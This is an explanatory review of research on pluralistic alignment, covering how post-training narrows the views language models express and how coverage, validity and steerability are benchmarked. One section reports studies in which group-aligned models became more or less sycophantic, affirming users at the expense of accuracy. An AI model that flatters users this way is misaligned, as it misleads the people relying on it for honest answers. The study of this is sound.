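# Measuring whether aligned language models cover plural human values

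## What would it mean for a model to cover plural human values?

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how language models should behave on questions where people reasonably disagree. In much alignment work, developers collect many people's judgements, combine them into one signal and train the model to follow it, as if human values had an average worth aiming at. This does no harm for arithmetic or spelling, but on gun laws or what adult children owe their parents, the average may be a view that few people hold, or only the majority's view.

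### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers train language models in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given the question "Should the city ban cars downtown?", a base model may continue with a case for the ban, a case against it, or a list of similar questions, because its training text contains all of these. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, preferences or rewards.

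The openly released Olmo 3 models illustrate how much data each stage of training uses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the 7-billion-parameter version through every stage. Its base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, then went through three steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million example answers. Direct preference optimization then used about 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts and rewarded answers that passed a check.

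Learning from human feedback is the kind of post-training that matters most for values. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. These people are usually hired annotators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" used in training, although project managers and clients often decide which values take priority.

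There is a mathematical reason to worry about minority views here, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp(\beta\, r(y)),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the base model's probability for that answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ grows as the penalty for leaving the base model weakens. Suppose every answer on one side of a dispute earns at least $\Delta$ more reward than every answer on the other side. The odds in favour of the better-rewarded side then rise by a factor of at least $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. With a base model that splits evenly and $\beta\Delta = 3$, that means odds of about 20 to 1; at $\beta\Delta = 6$ it means about 400 to 1. The gap in reward might itself come from a slight majority among the annotators.

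Self-alignment is post-training in which a model, rather than people, supplies most of the examples, labels or critiques, often guided by a few written principles. It is now common practice. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The company explained that Claude uses the document to write conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. Developers can also rely heavily on models without a constitution. For the Think variant of Olmo 3, two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million example answers.

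### Three things a model could do with disagreement

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of a city debating whether to expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50 per cent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access. What should a model do when someone asks it whether the city should expand them?

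*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for pluralistic alignment that most later work builds on, gives three answers. One is Overton pluralism, in which a single response presents the whole range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A view counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. Somebody has to decide where the window ends, and drawing it badly produces false balance by giving a fringe position the same space as a common one.

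Steerable pluralism concerns how a model responds when a user names a perspective. If the user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should work out what that priority implies for the streets and explain it coherently. A change in the answer is not enough to show that the model has done this, because, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, a model can react strongly to the name of a group by producing a stereotype of it. This can only be checked by comparing the answer with independent evidence about what the perspective involves or what members of the group think.

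Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Out of a thousand separate responses, about 500 would favour broad expansion, 300 expansion with exemptions and 200 the present arrangement. A researcher needs this to pilot a survey or simulate a population. It would work poorly for advising residents, since half of them would hear only the case for broad expansion.

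The three forms can conflict, so calling a model "pluralistic" is not very informative unless you name the form. A model that lays out all three positions every time satisfies Overton pluralism, but it never takes any of the positions, so its answers can't match the 50/30/20 split. Sorensen and colleagues already doubted that one model could always satisfy every definition, and they thought some definitions undesirable in some settings (a customer-support line has little use for randomly varying opinions).

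### What a measurement has to fix

Besides choosing among these behaviours, the measurer must name the reference population, meaning the people whose views define success, and decide how to elicit the model's views.

How accurate a model appears depends on the reference population. Wu and Bodhwani construct a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures still predicts the correct overall average of 50 per cent, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. The case is plausible, and an overall average can't rule it out. Using smaller groups creates a different problem, because a survey of a thousand people may include only a handful of, say, elderly Buddhist men, and their measured opinion will be mostly noise.

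The less obvious choice is how to elicit the model's answers. A researcher can read the probabilities a model gives to the labels A, B and C as its first token, sample many written answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value dispute and found that, at some stages of training, models that no longer picked the opposing option on a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions and reports that models cover fewer of those claims when the user reveals their own belief. The same model would therefore score differently depending on whether the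 test prompt included the user's opinion.

Wu and Bodhwani also counted which combinations of behaviour and population researchers have studied. They collected 70 works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 of these specified both a form of pluralism and an actual group of people to measure against, and because some papers did more than one thing, the 29 papers produced 38 entries:

| Form of pluralism | Population as a whole | By country or region | By subgroup | Total |
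|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The Overton row has two zeros because no paper in the collection tested whether a model's answer covers the range of views found within particular countries or subgroups. A study of a representative American sample belongs in the "population as a whole" column unless it compares places. The zero for steerable pluralism is probably less important, since a request to argue from a given viewpoint often names no population at all. These counts come from one search under one set of rules, and Wu and Bodhwani say they don't measure how common or important each kind of work is in the field.

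### Four kinds of narrowing

People who say that post-training makes models narrow may mean any of four things. The model's answers may vary less across repeated samples. The distribution of its answers may move further from that of a reference population. A single answer may contain fewer views. Or the model may change its answers less when asked for a particular perspective. All four involve a loss of range, and people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

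Variation across samples is the easiest to measure. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each Olmo 3 model and computed how far apart the answers were in meaning. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies, this variation fell by 78 per cent along the Think line. The more similar answers may still have expressed different opinions, because a measure that looks for logical contradictions between answers found more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's responses. The researchers could not tell whether this was real plurality or incoherence.

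Measuring sameness also requires a baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended query from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinct style of answer, all 50 would have come from one model. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that the original test was undemanding because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to one question share a good deal. They found that some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and that prompting alone reliably raised the measured diversity. They left open whether the hivemind is real.

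Distance from a population can change while variation stays put. Take the car-free streets again, and a model whose answers split 50/30/20 just as the residents' do. If training turns that into 20/30/50, the answers are exactly as varied as before and the match is gone. The reverse also happens: where 95 per cent of residents agree, a model that becomes less varied may be moving closer to them. So the comparison with people has to be made directly, and when Sorensen and colleagues made it for Google's Gemma 7B, on questions from international opinion surveys, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 for the base model to 0.52 after post-training. (The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.)

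*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how many views a single answer covers. In the study, 1,208 Americans rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own views on 60 contested questions. On average, the models covered between 0.35 and 0.41 of the distinct viewpoints, where 1.0 would mean all of them. This coverage is low, but the study can't show that post-training removed the missing views, because it included only finished assistants and no base models.

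Post-training may add views to each answer while making the answers more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Meta's Llama 2, five times each, before and after post-training. The average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Some of that rise might come from length alone, as the average answer grew from 37 words to 412. But the stances also became more uniform, because the base model had mostly argued yes or no, while the assistant mostly presented both sides. Overton pluralism therefore increased even as variation across samples fell. Two sides are still a modest range, and GPT-4 classified the stances, but the direction is clear enough to show that one kind of narrowing doesn't imply the others.

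How well a model can be steered is similarly distinct from how it behaves by default. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks where the model must adapt to information in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Post-training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

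Dierking and colleagues then showed that a developer can restore a model's ability to be steered without broadening its narrow default. They trained models on everyday dilemmas to favour one pole of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to choose the trained side almost every time and could no longer take the other side on request. The researchers then gave the Llama-3.1 versions a little extra training in recognising which answer expresses which value. Steering success rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the one-sided default mostly remained. The extra training used prompts worded much like the steering prompts, which may account for part of the recovery. Still, a test of default answers alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

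Narrowing is also distinct from a shift towards one side. A centrist answer can look neutral and still leave out most of what people think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores for seven models with separate ratings of political slant, and the models with broader coverage tended to get higher slant ratings (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that breadth makes a model look biased. But it gives some reason to doubt that training for neutrality will also produce breadth.

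Coverage is harder to check under self-alignment, where a model learns its values mostly from its own feedback. With human feedback, an outsider can at least ask who gave it and who was left out. But when a model gives the feedback, the range of views in the training signal probably depends on what that model already expresses, and a similar model used to score the result may overlook the same missing views. Does a model trained this way keep the breadth of human views, and could we tell if it didn't?

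## How is the range of views in a single answer measured?

To tell whether training has narrowed the range of views a model expresses, researchers need a way to measure that range. For a single answer, the natural measure is the share of the reasonable views on a question that the answer includes. Calculating it requires a list of those views and a way to decide which of them the answer covers. Both are harder than they sound, and most of the differences between benchmarks come from how their designers handled them.

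### From the Overton window to a score

Sorensen and colleagues call a possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer has to meet only the weaker standard described earlier, though a developer may rule some answers out on other grounds, such as safety. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reasonable question-answer pair, and the Overton window for a question, $W(x)$, is the set of answers $y$ for which $(x, y)$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$, meaning that its response contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one.

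Hardly any real response would pass that test, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned it into a proportion for their benchmark, OvertonBench. The coverage of a response is

$$\text{Coverage}(M, x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|} \sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\},$$

where $|W(x)|$ is the number of reasonable views and the term inside the sum is 1 if the response covers view $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over a set of $n$ questions:

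$$\text{OvertonScore}(M, X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Coverage}(M, x_i).$$

A view held by half the population and a view held by one person in fifty count equally here. In the weighted version, each view counts in proportion to $p_y$, the share of people who hold it:

$$\text{Coverage}_W(M, x) = \sum_{y \in W(x)} p_y\, \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}.$$

One of the benchmark's questions asks whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the researchers found six distinct views on it. Suppose an answer covers only two of them. One is that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61 per cent of participants believed, and the other is a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms gun rights, which about 5 per cent held. The answer's coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.66. An answer that covers only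 the other four views would score 0.67 unweighted and 0.34 weighted, so the two formulas rank the answers in opposite orders. The unweighted score is better if the concern is that minority views will be left out, but the weighted score makes more sense for a question with many rare views, where missing one of them matters less than missing what most people think.

### How OvertonBench finds the views and checks them

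Of the 60 questions, 15 are political questions from Model Slant, a study of how politically biased people find models' answers, and 45 are questions about values from PRISM, such as whether soulmates are real or whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers dropped political questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot group agreed, so the scores apply only to contested questions.

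The 1,208 participants matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, participants first wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read the eight models' answers in random order and rated each one from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements written by other participants. The earliest participants had no peer statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied starter statements, which a language model wrote for the PRISM questions. The study collected 28,992 ratings.

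The researchers identified distinct views by grouping people who voted similarly, using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. Since nobody votes on every statement, the method compares two people only on the statements they both voted on, without estimating missing votes. It adjusts the number of groups by splitting off people whose votes differ greatly from every group's and merging groups with similar votes. For each question, the researchers kept the settings that separated the groups most clearly. The average question had between seven and eight groups, and OvertonBench treats each one as a view in the Overton window.

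The advantage of this approach is that people, rather than a text-processing model, decide which statements belong together. Participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups. Part of that gap is guaranteed, because the researchers formed the groups from the same votes. The 49 per cent figure also suggests that some of the "distinct" views are similar, which is how Poole-Dayan and colleagues interpret it too.

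An answer counts as covering a view if the people who hold that view give it an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The paper's formal definition instead requires that a majority of them feel represented. If feeling represented means giving a 4 or a 5, the average rule is harder to satisfy. For example, if five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, three of them feel represented, but the average is 3.8 and the answer fails. Apart from exact ties, an answer can't pass the average rule without a majority feeling represented. If fewer than half of the group give at least a 4, the average stays below 4 even when all of those people give a 5 and everyone else gives a 3. The published scores are therefore probably lower than the formal definition would produce, though nobody has reported by how much. The researchers also tried thresholds down to 3.6 and found the same three models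 on top each time, which suggests that the top of the ranking is reliable but doesn't show how high the scores should be.

A rating of this kind measures whether people feel that an answer represents their view, which is a stricter test than whether the view appears in the text. On the gun-control question, OpenAI's o4-mini received the scores in the worked example, 0.33 and 0.66, and the other seven models scored zero. Those seven answers probably mentioned several positions, but too briefly or blandly for the people who held them to feel represented. Counting every view mentioned would have produced much higher scores, and would also have given credit for caricatures.

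### What the human ratings showed

The scores below include a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| | OvertonScore | Weighted OvertonScore |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
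| Average of the eight | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one view per question | 0.169 | – |
| Covering only the largest group | – | 0.524 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

An average of 0.39 means that a typical answer made roughly three of the seven or eight groups feel mostly represented. That is more than twice the 0.169 a model would score by satisfying a single group on every question, so the models were not satisfying only one group each time. The ranking of the models is less informative, because on the unweighted score only Gemma 3-27B differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain. All eight models were old by late 2026, and an automated judge, not people, scored the newer models the researchers tested.

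For the pooled figure, a view counts if any of the eight answers covers it. The rise from 0.39 to 0.687 shows that different models satisfied different groups. Almost a third of the views were still not adequately represented by any model, even though pooling gives each view eight chances to pass, including by luck. It is unclear whether one answer could do much better. The study had no human-written answers for comparison, and a perfect score would require a single response that leaves every group feeling mostly represented, including groups that flatly disagree.

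On the weighted measure, a hypothetical answer that covered only the largest group on each question would score 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, and DeepSeek V3 scored slightly higher, at 0.530. The models often failed to satisfy the majority, which is surprising because they are supposed to drift towards the majority view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, because people who share a view don't all agree on whether an answer represents it, and that this makes it harder for the average to reach 4.

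Disagreement inside a large group is a plausible cause, but I would separate it from noise.

The average of 30 ratings varies less by chance than the average of two. If every group's long-run average rating for an answer were 3.7, small groups would still average above 4 fairly often, while large groups almost never would. Large groups could therefore miss the threshold more often even if the models served them equally well.

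### Why coverage needs a companion

All of these numbers measure omissions. The original condition, $M(x) = W(x)$, also forbids additions, and nothing in the coverage formula penalises an answer for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ is the set that the model expresses, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

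Suppose people hold five distinct views on a question. One answer presents four views, three of which people hold, so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. Another answer lists 20 views, including all five, so its coverage is 1.0 and its validity is 5/20 = 0.25. The second answer scores higher on coverage alone, although a reader would have to pick the five real views out of fifteen invented ones. If the 20 items were instead the five views in four wordings each, validity would be 1.0, so the measurer has to merge duplicates before dividing.

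OvertonBench does not measure validity, and its design makes such a measure hard to add. Participants rate how well an answer represents their own view, so no one can rate a view that no participant holds. Validity also has a weakness because it depends on a complete list of human views. With 60 people per question, there is about a 55 per cent chance that the sample will miss a view held by one person in a hundred. A model that stated this view would then lose validity even though some people hold it.

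### Checking answers against a fixed list

Earlier benchmarks avoided surveying people by starting from a list of values. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which a main language model's answer summarises comments from several smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community. The test used situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists relevant values for situations such as taking down the website 4chan. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, measured the percentage of the listed values that each answer reflected. The system covered about 29 per cent of the values with either Llama 2-13B or ChatGPT as the main model, while the best alternative covered 23 per cent with Llama 2-13B and 19 per cent with ChatGPT.

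They also showed people pairs of answers and asked which better reflected pluralistic values. The new system won 63 per cent of the comparisons and lost 17 per cent against a model simply told to be diverse. When GPT-4 judged similar pairs, the lead was smaller, at 46 per cent to 30. Such comparisons can show that one answer is broader than another, but both might still leave out most of the views people hold.

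*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same check to health, using 1,649 situations to test Overton pluralism. For "Abstain from vaccination", the listed values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Unlike in the earlier test, a simple instruction to reflect diverse values covered more of the listed values than Modular Pluralism did across the post-trained versions of all eight models (32 per cent against 18 per cent for ChatGPT). Shetty and colleagues think the community models' comments miss much of what matters in health, which is plausible because Feng and colleagues trained the default community models on political news and social media. Whatever the reason, a method's lead on one list of values is poor evidence of how it will do on another.

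A fixed list of values takes little work to use and gives every model the same target, but it doesn't distinguish between opposing views that rest on the same value. Two people can both care about autonomy and disagree about whether employers may require vaccination, and an answer that mentions autonomy gets the same credit whichever person's view it presents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also object that the Value Kaleidoscope list isn't grounded in data from real people, so an answer can cover all of it and still leave out views that people would express themselves.

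### Drawing views from discussions and debates

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) gets human views from online discussions instead of a survey. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, is built from about 1,200 threads in three Reddit communities, which cover economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. The evaluation method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single claims, clusters the claims and summarises each cluster as one viewpoint. A judge model then identifies which viewpoints a response expresses. PluralEval reports both recall (coverage) and precision (validity), so it can penalise padding as well as omission.

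The main weakness of this method is the judge model. When two people checked 100 of its decisions, they agreed with it 80 per cent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a related but subtly different opinion as a match, so coverage scores are probably too high. Mundada and colleagues reply that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. That is true only if it is about equally lenient with each model, and it might well be more lenient with a model that writes in vague generalities than with one that makes specific claims.

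The paper's peer reviewers also pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so its threads are a skewed reference population. One reviewer noted that an experiment on coverage pooled several responses to the same prompt, whereas a user normally sees one. Another asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this is hard to test because a rater would have to know every viewpoint in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view, which is probably the best argument for paying for human ratings.

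What counts as one view also affects the score. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, a study of book reviews, shows how much.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared reviews that models generate with reviews that people write. When Gemini 2.5 was prompted to write as a series of different personas, its reviews together covered 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage of perspectives, defined as combinations of topics within one review, was considerably lower for every model.

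In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell views apart. They took 762 arguments for and against 100 claims from Kialo, a debating website, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as five Reddit-style comments. This gave them 3,810 passages whose opinions they already knew. The benchmark measures the skills a judge model needs to score breadth, rather than the breadth of a model's own answers.

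In one task, twelve models read several passages joined together and counted the distinct opinions. The best, QwQ-32B, got the exact number 36 per cent of the time. On the inputs that every model got wrong, 72 per cent of the answers were too high, apparently because models mistook new wording for a new opinion. In another task, models had to match a passage to its original argument. They usually found the correct side of the debate but often confused similar arguments on that side, such as the claim that trophy hunting helps conservation and the claim that it benefits local communities. This looks like the same error Mundada and colleagues found in their judge model.

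People did better at matching, with 91 per cent correct against 85 per cent for the best model. But they counted the opinions correctly only 44 per cent of the time, and their average error of about one opinion was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's. An error of that size can noticeably change a coverage score, because coverage divides by the number of distinct views. An answer that covers two views scores 0.33 if a researcher finds six views in total, 0.40 if they find five and 0.29 if they find seven.

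## How is faithfulness to a requested perspective measured?

Coverage applies to answers that aren't tailored to anyone in particular. When a user asks for a specific perspective, such as a Japanese retiree's, the relevant standard is steerable pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues define formally. Let $A$ be the set of attributes a developer wants the model to be able to reflect, such as cultural groups, schools of thought or single values. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$ from $A$, the model produces a response $M(x, a)$. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if every such response faithfully reflects $a$, meaning the response is consistent with $a$ or follows from it.

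A changed answer alone doesn't show faithfulness. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation* gave models personas from different backgrounds and found that some models' results drifted by almost 12 per cent from the baseline. These models clearly reacted to the personas, but the figure doesn't measure whether their answers moved toward the requested perspectives.

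### Distance before and after steering

Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the model's distance from the group's real answers twice, once without steering and once with it:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g).$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers among real members of group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without steering, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when steered towards the group, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. A positive $\Delta_g$ means that steering brought the model closer to the group.

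Suppose 60 per cent of a group support a policy, while the unsteered model supports it in 40 per cent of its answers. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest distance is the gap in support, so the model starts 0.20 away. Three steered models might then do the following:

| Steered model's support | Distance after steering | $\Delta_g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 75% | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 95% | 0.35 | −0.15 |

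The model at 55 per cent has moved towards the group. The model at 95 per cent has also moved in the right direction, but so far that it now describes the group worse than the unsteered model did. The diagnostic detects this caricature. The model at 75 per cent also exaggerates the group's support but still gets a positive score, because in this example the score stays positive until support reaches 80 per cent. A researcher should therefore also report whether the model ended up above or below the human figure.

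Wu and Bodhwani add that a good result should hold when the request is reworded. Rewording changed some answers in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which had models answer survey questions as people with particular demographic profiles. When the same profile was rewritten as a sentence instead of a bulleted list, about 9 per cent of the answers from two Claude models changed, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when the identical prompt was repeated.

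### What a model can be steered to

The evidence needed depends on whose perspective was requested. For a country or a political group, researchers need a survey with enough respondents to estimate how members' opinions are distributed. Since members disagree, no single answer can represent the group, so researchers have to compare distributions or check a range of views.

Measuring faithfulness to a written value or ethical framework may not require a survey. Sorensen and colleagues note that a framework can allow only one faithful answer to a hard moral question. The test is then whether the response follows from the framework, which human annotators or a reward model trained for that value can judge. A broad value such as autonomy will usually allow more disagreement about which responses are faithful than a strict rule against lying.

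Personas fall between these cases. A profile of a 70-year-old farmer with strong religious beliefs seems to describe a real person, but if a model invented it, nobody's answers can confirm the result. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish a plausible persona from a sampled respondent. An invented persona can usefully show that a model's behaviour is controllable, but not that the behaviour matches any real person's.

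### Steering between objectives

A user may also want a particular balance between objectives, such as more helpfulness at some cost in caution. Sorensen and colleagues propose trade-off steerable benchmarks for this. The benchmark scores a model on several objectives $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and combines the scores with a trade-off function, for example a weighted sum $f = w_1 o_1 + \dots + w_n o_n$. Each $f$ in a set $\mathcal{F}$ represents a different balance. If $M_f$ is the model steered to $f$, its total score is

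$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} f(M_f).$$

For example, suppose a model is scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, under two trade-offs. One gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and the other reverses the weights. A steerable model that scores 0.9 on whichever objective the user favours and 0.5 on the other has a weighted score of 0.82 under each trade-off, or 1.64 in total. A model that scores 0.7 on both objectives regardless of the request has a total of 1.40.

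However, a model that ignores the request and always scores 0.85 on both totals 1.70 and beats the steerable model, because the sum mixes steerability with general ability. Sorensen and colleagues also give a formal condition for steerability, which requires $M_f$ to do at least as well on $f$ as the same model steered to any other trade-off, but a model that never changes meets it by tying. Reporting the size of the difference would help, since steering the steerable model to the wrong trade-off lowers its score from 0.82 to 0.58, while the fixed model's score stays the same.

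The method also assumes that people can trade values against each other at some rate, which many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values deny. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this type for language models.

### Training models on a country's values

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether survey answers can teach a model a country's values. The researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. Language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's stated values and one that went against them. The dataset contains about 500,000 examples. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan,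 Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

The test uses a different source of human evidence, a study of about 17,300 middle managers called GLOBE. GLOBE scores each society on nine cultural dimensions, such as how willingly people accept unequal power. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The researchers then averaged the gaps between the model's scores and the country's.

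Training reduced this error by between 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India, compared with the unsteered model. These figures are the steering diagnostic as a share of the starting distance, so more than 70 per cent of the original error remained even for India. A prompt that named the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which is within the range of chance.

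Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Of these, 104 compared the trained models with the unsteered one. Their probability of choosing the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could have been chance. The other 72 people, in India and Brazil, compared PLURAL's models with ones trained on Community Alignment, an existing dataset of people's preferences. PLURAL's models had a clear advantage in India (0.62) but almost none in Brazil (0.52).

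The advantage on ordinary questions is probably smaller, because the researchers used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most. Raters also judged what was typical of their country, so a national stereotype could score well.

Each trained model's cultural profile moved closer to that of its own country, but the models remained much more alike than the countries are. Their profiles kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the real countries' profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, without the contrasting ones, preserved 30 per cent, so the data contained more of the variation than the main method captured.

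### Side effects of aligning a model to a group

A model that moves towards a group's opinions may also change in other ways. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used three methods to align four open models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, which produced 156 steered versions. One method put a one-line persona in the prompt, and the other two trained the model on the group's most common survey answers.

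The training partly worked. On held-out questions where groups had different top answers, the unsteered models chose a given group's top answer 29.1 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimization raised this to 40.6 per cent, while the persona raised it only to 30.2 per cent. The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. Models aligned to women gained about three times as much as models aligned to men, and the gap in fit between Democrats and Republicans, which favoured Democrats, roughly doubled.

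Zhao and colleagues looked for side effects using prompts that revealed nothing about the user's identity. In one test of sycophancy, the models replied to 200 Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and had been told by other users that they were. After training, the Democrat-aligned models affirmed these people more than before, and the Republican-aligned models affirmed them less. The Republican result held for all four base models and the Democratic result for three. On a second measure of sycophancy, which used factual questions, the Democrat-aligned models became less sycophantic, abandoning fewer correct answers when a user challenged them.

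A single sycophancy score would hide much of this because increases and decreases partly cancel out. Across the 156 versions, the average size of the changes was twice the net average change. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the changes may not all be sycophancy. A model may affirm an author because it has absorbed the group's moral view of the dispute, which is closer to what the training was for. They trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may come from the randomness of training.

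### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A language model might reach a group's conclusions for reasons the group would not recognise. Weller and Barkett (2026) studied this in organisations in *Whose Alignment?*, using past decisions as the human evidence. They fitted the same type of statistical model to an organisation's decisions and to a language model's decisions on the same cases, which showed how much weight each gave to every feature of a case. They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the sets are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

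In one experiment, five models judged applicants from a German credit dataset, half of them good risks and half bad. GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent of the applicants and DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent, yet their accuracy was similar, at 48.3 and 52.5 per cent. All five models performed near chance, and approving everyone or rejecting everyone would give exactly 50 per cent accuracy on a balanced set. The similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that different decision processes led to the same results.

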